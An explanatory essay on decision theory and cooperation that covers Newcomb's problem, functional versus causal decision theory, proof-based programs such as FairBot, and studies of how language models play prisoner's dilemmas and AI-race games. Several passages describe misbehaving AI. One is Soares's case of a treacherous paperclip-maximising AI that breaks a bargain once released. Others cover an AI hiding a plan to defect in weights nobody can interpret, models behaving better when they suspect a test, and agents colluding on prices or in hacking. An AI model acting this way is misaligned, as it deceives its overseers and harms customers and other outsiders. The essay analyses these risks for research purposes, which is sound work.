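The same number appears in Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle in this debate. A player can take a closed box, or take both it and a clear box containing $1,000. Somebody has already predicted her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if they predicted she would leave the clear one. Nate Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, says she should take only the closed box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. The numbers match because the two problems have the same structure, with the prediction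 in the place of the twin's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing this equivalence in 1979.

A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself justify cooperating. Suppose 80% of players cooperate whatever Ann does. If she cooperates, Ben has an 80% chance of matching her, which is above the threshold. But if she defects, he is still 80% likely to cooperate, so she expects 4.2 from defecting and 2.4 from cooperating. The formula applies only if Ann thinks Ben is less likely to cooperate when she defects. Functional decision theory also requires that link to come from the two players' decision procedures, not from an accidental correlation like the one in the termite letter.

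### Do other drivers mirror your choice?

The calculation for the company with 62 cars also applies to a single driver who cares only about her own journey, if enough others make the same choice she does. Suppose m of the other 99 drivers will do whatever she does. Weaving saves her 60 seconds, but each of those m drivers then weaves too and delays her by a second, so she should stay in her lane if m is more than 60.

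The weaker the link between her choice and the other drivers' choices, the more drivers there must be for staying in lane to save her time. Suppose her weaving raises the probability that each other driver weaves by r. The expected delay to her is 99r seconds, so she should stay in lane only if that is more than the 60 seconds she saves by weaving, which requires r to be above about 61 percentage points. If each driver's choice matches hers with the same probability whichever choice she makes, that probability has to be above about 80%.

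Strangers almost certainly fall short of this. They behave alike in some ways because the same jam makes them all impatient. But a driver who already knows that she is impatient, and that everyone else probably is too, learns little more about them from her own decision to weave. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. If you can feel the urge that drives your choice, acting on it gives you no further evidence. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses it to argue that most everyday situations that people compare with Newcomb's problem aren't really like it.

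Only drivers who work through the same argument make choices that depend on hers in the sense that matters for functional decision theory. Most drivers have never heard of the argument, and many change lanes out of habit. If there are five drivers who do work through it, staying in lane saves her 5 seconds and loses her 60.

Cars with identical software are much better candidates, but they don't receive identical inputs. One car has a gap on its left while another is stuck behind a lorry. The copies do share a rule, such as "take a gap if it will save a minute". If 80 other cars run the same program and would all apply the same rule, a car that weaves saves 60 seconds but loses 80 to the others' weaving. If only 30 others run it, the car still gains 30 seconds overall, so even functional decision theory recommends weaving. And if passengers' settings or random variation reduce r to 0.7, the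 car loses only 56 seconds with 80 copies on the road, so weaving saves it 4 seconds overall.

### Is it rational to cooperate with a copy?

A causal theorist would reply that Ann cannot affect Ben's choice, and that defecting gains her more whichever choice he makes. A friend who could see Ben's choice and wanted Ann to get as much as possible would tell her to defect in either case.

One of the friend's comparisons is between 3 and 5, but Ann can't get 5 if she and Ben are exact copies. They run the same program on the same inputs, so if Ben has cooperated, she will too. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that Ann should judge each act by its effects, and that her act has no effect on Ben's choice.

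The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes the causal side in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he explains why he recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper when he reviewed it for a journal. The journal rejected the paper. In his version of the copy case, two prisoners each get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets 10 years. Schwarz agrees that people who stay silent fare better against their copies, but he thinks that confessing is the rational choice and that it is better to be irrational in these situations.

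Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this reply. They accept that somebody could reward any silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that this wouldn't make the rule rational. But they argue that with a copy, or a predictor in Newcomb's problem, the result depends only on what people choose, not on how they decide, and anyone can choose to cooperate. They also argue that calling the choice irrational assumes the conclusion, because its rationality is what the two sides disagree about.

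In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would agree to bind herself to taking only the closed box if she could do so before anyone predicted her choice, because her commitment would cause the prediction. Similarly, before somebody copies Ann, causal decision theory recommends giving her a rule to cooperate with her copy, because the copy will then have the rule too. So a programmer who accepts causal decision theory and one who accepts functional decision theory could write the same software. They would still disagree about what a program should do if it has no such rule when the game begins.

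Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should build into an agent, but he denies that functional decision theory always does best by that test. Somebody might set out to punish agents that use it, and it can do badly even when nobody does. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children, and he has a worse life than a causal decision theorist would.

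A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the father must have had the same reason, as must the grandfather and every generation before him. If every generation was certain to follow the theory, nobody could be in this situation. Schwarz answered that he hadn't assumed certainty, so the situation is possible. He granted that selfish agents who use functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is how well a theory does in each situation, however the agent got there. He admits that he can't prove this. The two sides seem to agree about how well the agents do, but disagree about whether to judge a theory by the average across a population or by the result in each situation.

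Schwarz's more technical objection is harder to answer. A program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If Ann's procedure outputs "cooperate", functional decision theory still requires her to consider what would happen if it output "defect", which is like considering what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false sum, so the theory needs some other rule for what changes and what stays the same when she imagines the different output.

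Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that this rule is missing, and that there is also no account of when two procedures are similar enough to count as the same. Neither gap matters much for exact copies. But for cars from two rival companies, whose programs may have been trained on similar roads but share no code, the recommendation depends entirely on how similar two procedures must be to count as the same.

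Schwarz also suggests a simpler way to get cooperation by building agents that care about each other. Suppose Ann follows causal decision theory but gives Ben's payoff a weight of w, where her own has a weight of 1. If Ben cooperates, she values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so she cooperates when w is above 2/3. If he defects, she cooperates when w is above 1/4. Cooperating is therefore her dominant move when w is above 2/3, whether or not Ben is anything like her.

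In the jam, the first driver who stays in lane loses 60 seconds and saves the other drivers 99 seconds in total. She will stay if she values a stranger's second at more than 61% of her own. If she cared only about her own time, her choice would have to shift each of the others' choices by the same 61%. That much concern for strangers is a lot to expect of a tired commuter, but a programmer can write it into a car's software.

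### Why sharing a decision theory isn't enough

Accepting the arguments for cooperating with a copy doesn't make an agent generous. Soares points out that an agent following functional decision theory will defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent defects and gets 5, while the rock gets 0.

An agent may cooperate with rocks if other players care how it treats them. In Soares's example, 10% of opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With Ann's payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 every time. One that defects against rocks gets 5 from 10% of its opponents and 1 from the rest, an average of 1.4. Its average is lower only because the other 90% defect against it.

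Soares argues against the hope that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would spare something for humanity out of a general habit of cooperation. He imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would cooperate with other agents whose choices depended on its own, because that would get it more paperclips. It would have the same reason to cooperate with humans only if their decision to release it depended on whether it would really keep its side of a bargain. If they release it on a guess that there is a 50% chance it will share the universe with them, a treacherous AI gets released just as easily as an honest one, and makes twice as many paperclips. Soares doubts that anyone who could tell the two apart would need the bargain, since they could probably build an AI with better goals instead.

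Two agents with the same decision theory may also choose differently. DiGiovanni distinguishes the theory an agent uses from its whole decision procedure, which includes how it models the problem, which evidence it notices and what shortcuts it takes. Two driving programs might both follow functional decision theory, but one might treat a merge as a prisoner's dilemma and the other as a game of chicken. Knowing that they share a theory would then not help either program much in predicting what the other will do.

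Even agents that can reliably cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma may not be able to agree on a bargain. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players know which outcome they want to reach together. DiGiovanni worries more about cases where several outcomes are better for everyone than conflict, but each side prefers a different one. Suppose two companies, with 60 and 40 cars, want to take turns at a lane closure. The larger company proposes dividing the turns in proportion to the number of cars, and the smaller one proposes equal shares. Either plan would be better for both than fighting for every gap.

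Each company can gain by committing to its plan before it hears the other's, because the other may then give in. If both commit early, they get the fight that neither wanted. DiGiovanni notes that mirroring would prevent this, but that each side has an incentive not to mirror and to make its demand depend as little as possible on the other's. More intelligent agents may still have this problem, because the obstacle is the other agent's incentives rather than a lack of skill.

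### Programs that read each other's code

Ann and Ben could cooperate without settling these philosophical questions if each could check what the other was going to do. Suppose each submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. As DiGiovanni points out, causal decision theory is enough here because one program's code causally affects what the other does.

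The simplest program that works follows the rule "cooperate if the other program's code is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". Suppose Ben submits it. If Ann submits it too, both programs find a match and cooperate, and she gets 3. If she submits anything else, Ben's program defects, and she gets at most 1. She can't gain by switching, and neither can he, so two selfish players cooperate in a single game without promises or punishments. However, if Ben's program always defects, Ann can't get more than 1 whatever she submits, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

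The economists R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each found this program in the 1980s. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. It can never get the sucker's payoff, but it is extremely fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch (2016) notes that it will defect against a copy that differs only by a comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. If cars used this rule, a routine update could make the old and new versions defect against each other. A list of approved programs would help, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

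A more flexible program could simulate its opponent to see what it does. But Ann's program would simulate Ben's, which would simulate Ann's, and so on forever. DiGiovanni mentions a recursive method that avoids this. In a simple version, each program cooperates outright, say, 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against such a program, one that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is much less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

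### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced simulation with proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds no proof. As long as the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet. If both cooperate, each was right to do so, and if both defect, each was right about that too. Barasz and colleagues give a proof, first found by Vladimir Slepnev, that they cooperate. It works even if Ann and Ben have written their FairBots differently:

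1. Ann's program cooperates if it can prove that Ben's will, and Ben's cooperates if it can prove that Ann's will.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program could then prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate.
3. The system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. They find it, and they do.

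The result depends on what the programs do by default. Suppose they instead cooperated unless they could prove the other would defect. The same four steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", would show that both defect.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though a selfish player would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table shows what each program earns against the others using Ann and Ben's payoffs.

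| Program | vs CooperateBot | vs DefectBot | vs CliqueBot | vs FairBot | vs PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five, but Barasz and colleagues show that no program can be the best against every possible opponent. For any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. One of their examples, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot.

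Taking advantage of CooperateBot may seem unkind, but Barasz and colleagues argue that almost anything could count as a CooperateBot if described the right way. A cold virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put you in hospital, but you have no duty to return the favor by spreading it to your colleagues. Soares's rock is a similar case. Their answer is less reassuring when the CooperateBot is a courteous human driver.

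FairBot and PrudentBot show that robust cooperation is possible in a single game, but they are far from practical. The programs need each other's true source code and may need an enormous amount of time to search for proofs. A version that checks only proofs up to a certain length still works if the limit is high enough, and Critch's paper proves a form of Löb's theorem for such limited programs. Barasz and colleagues say that their results don't apply directly to people and would not be straightforward to apply to governments or companies. Machine learning researchers still use the idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof to show that agents whose behaviour depends on one another's programs can reach a cooperative equilibrium.

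### When programs can see only how similar they are

Modern AI systems make proofs about code even harder. Their behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values, called weights, which people can read but mostly can't interpret. Soares warns that an AI could hide a plan to defect in the parts nobody understands. A more perceptive AI might notice the plan even if a human reader missed it.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues studied a less demanding kind of transparency, in which players see only a single number measuring how similar they are, rather than each other's code or weights. They proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. They also found that agents could learn to cooperate this way with simple machine-learning methods, whereas learning to cooperate with full access is difficult.

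One number can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program that cooperates if the reported difference between the two programs is below some limit. If Ann changes hers to always defect, the difference rises above the limit and Ben's program defects too, so she gets 1 instead of the 3 she would get if both cooperated. This works only if the number reflects how the programs behave. If it measured only how many lines of code differ, Ann could change the one line that matters, stay under the limit and get 5 by defecting while Ben's program cooperates.

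*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines an equilibrium for players who are partly similar. When a player considers changing her strategy, she treats this as evidence that similar players will change theirs in the same way, to a degree b between 0 and 1. The result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and the players are exact copies when b is 1. Full cooperation is the only equilibrium in some of the paper's games once b is above 1/2, and in others once it is above 2/3.

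Ann and Ben's game shows where such numbers come from. Suppose both plan to cooperate, and b is the probability that Ben would change his plan in the same way as Ann. If she switches to defecting, she expects b + 5(1 − b), or 5 − 4b, which is less than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation when b is above 1/2. But she could also plan to defect just 1% of the time. If Ben did the same, they would rarely defect together, so she would gain 2 when she defected and lose 3 about as often when he did. She therefore expects to gain from this plan if b is below 2/3. So when b is between 1/2 and 2/3, the players are similar enough that neither would switch to always defecting, but each may still defect occasionally.

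## How do current language models play these games?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from an enormous amount of text, and developers then train them further to be useful. Nobody built them to follow a particular decision theory. To see how they play, researchers describe a game in words and ask for a move. Some models cooperate in nearly every prisoner's dilemma and others in almost none, and rewording the game can greatly change how often the same model cooperates.

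### Ten rounds against the same opponent

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2022 and 2023 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. OpenAI's GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in the rest.

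Refusing to forgive the opponent gave GPT-4 90 points instead of 72, but it left the opponent with 10 instead of 82, so the pair scored 54 fewer points in total. GPT-4 was more forgiving when the researchers told it that players sometimes make mistakes. When they told it exactly what this opponent would do, it defected in all ten rounds, so a failure to see that the opponent would cooperate doesn't fully explain its refusal to forgive.

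Newer models differ much more from one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The standard prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's, and the instructions specified ten rounds. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows three models that behaved very differently.

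| Model | Cooperation overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Opus 4.6 played something close to tit for tat. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did roughly the opposite, cooperating after 22.2% of its opponents' defections but only 14.3% of their cooperative moves.

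Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and then always defected in round ten, when nobody could punish it. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, while cooperating throughout earns 30. Two players who both defect only in the last round get 28 each. If they followed the textbook argument, reasoning backwards from the last round and defecting from the start, they would get only 10 each.

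Affonso suggests that models like Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, since they often cooperate even in the final round. But he also says they may not reason backwards from the end. The figures fit the second explanation quite well, so Opus 4.6 may have played the last round like any other. Its opponents were simple programs, some of which defect often. If 59% of them cooperated in round nine, Opus 4.6's usual tendency to copy its opponent would produce a cooperation rate of about 57% in round ten.

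The overall cooperation rates also aren't directly comparable, because the models faced different opponents. The 16 smaller models played against one another as well as against simple programs. The nine most capable models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against the simple programs, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A model that plays tit for tat cooperates in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperates, but only once with a program that always defects, so its cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponent.

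Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. This partly reflects size, because Nano is the smallest model in its family. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4%. Cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A business that upgrades its AI agent could therefore end up with an agent that negotiates very differently, even if it changes nothing else.

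### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Some models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. If they use those steps to work out that defection is dominant, better reasoning could make them worse partners. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. Each model played each game 100 times, and each game lasted one round. In the public goods game, four players could contribute to a pot that was doubled and split equally among them.

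| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with a single step to 33% with fifteen. However, GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and one of its lists ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest. The extra steps may have given it a selfish goal as well as making it reason for longer.

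Researchers put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o cooperated less, while o1 cooperated a little more. But the more o1 players a group had, the less the group earned, from an average of 3,932 points with none to 740 with four. The same pattern appeared in simulated traffic, where pushy drivers were faster than patient ones but slowed everyone down.

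Punishment might help such groups, but the punisher has to give something up. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose each round whether to join a group whose members could punish or reward one another. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and contributions grew by 60% before the group split them. A member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

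Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round and GPT-4o contributed 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed more when the researchers set it to reason for longer, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 12.6 at the highest. Oddly, its earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Its earnings probably fell because it also punished more relative to how much it rewarded.

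Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a model less cooperative. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so it's hard to say what caused the gap between them. Switching reasoning on within one model is a fairer test, and the effect is often small. Reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma by four percentage points. In Affonso's trials, the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 28.5% to 26.5%.

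### What models do when the stakes sound real

These games are abstract, and a model may behave differently when people's lives seem to depend on its choice. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about serious risks. They began with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways in which AI could cause harm, and used GPT-5.1 to turn them into games:

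1. It picked out 604 risks that involve several parties with choices to make.
2. It matched each of them with every game that might fit, such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt.
3. It wrote a story with payoffs for each match.
4. It graded the stories for realism and for whether they fitted their game, and the researchers kept the 85% that passed.

Each risk matched three games on average, so even a careful description of a danger often doesn't show which game the parties are playing. The same model wrote and graded the stories, which is a weakness. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the stories by game and agreed with each other on 26.

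In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development, while a rival country faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up.

Cobben and colleagues paired each model with itself and counted how often the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. Pairs did so 61% of the time on average across all the stories. The table shows some results for three of the six games.

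| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Greed and fear help explain these differences. Gemini 3 Flash usually cooperated in chicken, which has greed without fear, and in the stag hunt, which has fear without greed. It defected most of the time only in the prisoner's dilemma, which has both and makes defecting the dominant choice. This is close to how a selfish but trusting player would behave.

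GPT-5.2's behavior is harder to explain as selfishness, because it cooperated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. It may have been playing safe, but two GPT-5.2 players who would both prefer the stag do worse if they both play safe.

Much of the cooperation depended on the story. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the best joint outcome became 10.6 percentage points less common on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 cooperated in a one-round prisoner's dilemma about friends. GPT-4 argued that it should cooperate because it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. In textbook game theory, the lack of a later round is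 a reason to defect.

Models sometimes behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten of the models for signs of this suspicion, and it found them in only 0.34% of cases. This is reassuring, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

The researchers also added a sentence or two to the stories describing ways to encourage cooperation. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommends a move to each side, which raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across six models. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points overall, and in chicken they increased crashes, where neither side yields, from 6% to 38%. Letting the players exchange messages first increased crashes to 26%. If you believe the other driver will swerve, your best move is to drive straight, so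 two players who both receive this assurance may crash.

### An AI race in which players lose count

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models run imaginary companies in a race to develop AI. In each round, a company could develop safely or take a faster, unsafe path and risk losing everything if it won. The researchers compared seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using 60 recorded plays of the two-company race for each model.

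In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to GPT-5-nano, at 22%, but the two seemed to respond to different things. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next move. For Sonnet 5, the rival's previous move accounted for 51% of the weight. For GPT-5-nano, it accounted for only 4%, while the gap between the companies accounted for 44%. These are only correlations, and the result for GPT-5-nano is unreliable because it made so few unsafe choices that the prediction was no better than chance when safe and unsafe choices counted equally.

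Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe path when the risk of losing everything was low, and almost never when the risk was high. Its overall rate of 33% is therefore a poor guide to what it would do in either case.

The models also reacted differently to falling behind. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 19.7% of the time when it was leading and 33.1% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano made them about 85% of the time regardless of its position. When the instructions described the company's boss as a keen risk-taker, GPT-5-nano was instead less safe when it was leading. Being in the lead may not have caused this, because companies also get into the lead by making unsafe choices.

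All of this assumes that the players can follow the race. Pham and colleagues tested this assumption with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven in the main comparison.

| What the model had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall the rules | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
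| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could recite the rules and still lose track of who was ahead. Its choices also depended on labels that should have made no difference. The researchers told the same race as several stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different choices from a plain version of the game when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe.

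This is a problem for any experiment that counts moves. If a model picks the unsafe option half the time, it may be weighing speed against danger, but it may also have miscounted the score or slightly prefer one letter. Its choices are evidence about how it handles competition only if it is responding to the competition. Larger models may keep track of the game much better than this small one, but researchers need to check before they infer motives from the results. They can ask the model to work out the score, and rename the options to see whether its choices stay the same.

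The same caution applies to cooperation that looks admirable. A model that cooperates because the cooperative option is listed first will stop when the order changes. In Cobben and colleagues' simplest coordination game, where two players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the options reduced success by 10.5 percentage points.

### Do models treat copies of themselves differently?

Many businesses use the same few models, so an AI agent may often deal with a copy of itself. If the agent knows this, functional and evidential decision theory both give it a reason to cooperate that it wouldn't have with a stranger.

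Models don't choose quite like Ann and Ben, because there is usually some randomness in their output. Suppose two copies each cooperate with probability x, independently of each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each expects

3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 3x − x².

Each copy's expected payoff rises steadily from 1 when x, the probability of cooperating, is 0 to 3 when x is 1. At the 16% cooperation rate that Li and Shirado found for o1, the expected payoff would be about 1.45, and at GPT-4o's 95%, about 2.95. If a model could choose x for all its copies at once, it would do best to choose 1.

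In Cobben and colleagues' main results, each model played against a copy of itself, but the stories described the other player as a rival government or company. The cooperation they observed therefore isn't evidence that a model recognised its copy. When they paired different models, the best joint outcome became 6 percentage points less common on average, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss. One would expect this if a model like Claude Opus 4.5 keeps cooperating with partners that defect.

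*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition more directly, with a repeated public goods game. Even if a model cooperates more when told that it is playing itself, this doesn't show that it has reasoned through the twin argument. It might just be responding to the idea of a copy, as GPT-4 responded to a story about friends.

Researchers can also ask models about decision theory directly, as Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) did with Newcomb-like problems. But a model that endorses evidential decision theory when asked may still defect when it is running a business, particularly if it is told to make as much money as possible.

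Instructions can also remove the similarity that gives copies of a model a reason to cooperate. In Pham and colleagues' races, GPT-5.4-nano played for companies whose bosses ranged from cautious to bold. When it was in the lead, it chose the unsafe path 3.3% of the time for the most cautious bosses and 99.3% of the time for the boldest. Two rival companies could use the same model but, by giving it different instructions, get agents that make very different choices. Similarity can support cooperation only if the agents behave alike after receiving their instructions, which identical weights don't guarantee.

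A model could get around this by writing a complete strategy in advance, as a program, instead of choosing one move at a time. People can inspect a written strategy before they use it, which they can't easily do with a model's weights. But a strategy that only responds to the other player's past moves still depends on the game being repeated. To cooperate in a single game, as FairBot does, the programs would have to read each other's code.

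### When cooperation harms everyone else

More cooperation within a group can harm people outside it, as when firms agree to keep their prices high.

Suppose two AI agents set prices for two rival shops that buy an item for $5 each. Each of 100 customers buys one from the cheaper shop, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge $9, each makes $200. If both charge $8, each makes $150. If only one charges $8, it gets all the customers and makes $300, while the other makes nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the shops, but customers pay $100 more in total if the agents cooperate and both charge $9 than if both charge $8.

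The agents don't need an explicit agreement. By the formula for repeated games, high prices can last if each agent gives the next day at least two-thirds of the weight it gives today, since (300 − 200)/(300 − 150) is 2/3. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error settled on collusive prices without being programmed to. Language models that reward cooperation and punish defection, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's games, might be able to do the same. It is unclear whether they would in a real market, and the answer would probably depend heavily on their instructions.

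Agents could also cooperate to cause harm more directly. If a group of them tried to break into a company's computers, working together well would make things worse for the company.

A test that rewards cooperation can easily miss this. Cobben and colleagues' measure adds up the two players' payoffs, so $9 would score as the best price, because the shops together make $400 instead of $300. Counting the extra $100 that customers pay as a loss would cancel the whole gain. If the higher price also made some customers go without, cooperation between the shops would leave people worse off overall.

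## Are AI developers in a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether the companies and governments that build AI are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each of them would gain or lose. There is no agreed set of payoffs, and most of the numbers are guesses. In the main formal models, developers face a prisoner's dilemma when being first is worth a great deal and the danger from hurrying is moderate. When the danger is greater, the same models usually produce a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

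### Who is racing, and what counts as defecting?

AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors, while states compete for economic and military power. A company defects by releasing a model before testing is finished, or by moving researchers from safety work to making the model more capable. A state defects by encouraging its companies to do either, or by continuing development when other states pause.

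Drivers or AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each of them gains by hurrying whatever the others do, but would still prefer everyone being careful to everyone hurrying. Seeing developers hurry doesn't show which game they are in, because players also hurry in a deadlock, and in a stag hunt when they distrust each other.

The answer may differ between companies and states. Suppose two governments would both slow down if they trusted each other, but each country has several companies that would gain customers by hurrying. The governments are in a stag hunt while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a treaty would work only if each government could make its own companies obey. Most of the models below leave this problem out because they treat each country as a single player.

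### Why a close race is more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. Care slows a team down, but if the winning team takes too little care, the result may be a disaster for everyone.

In a simple version of the model, two teams know each other's ability, and each chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus s, and the faster team wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, using the winner's s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

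Suppose the leading team is more capable than the other by d. If the leader takes care s, the other team can overtake it by taking slightly less care than s − d. Overtaking is worth about s − d to that team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will overtake if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore can't take more care than d/e without losing the race. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

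| Size of the lead (d) | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

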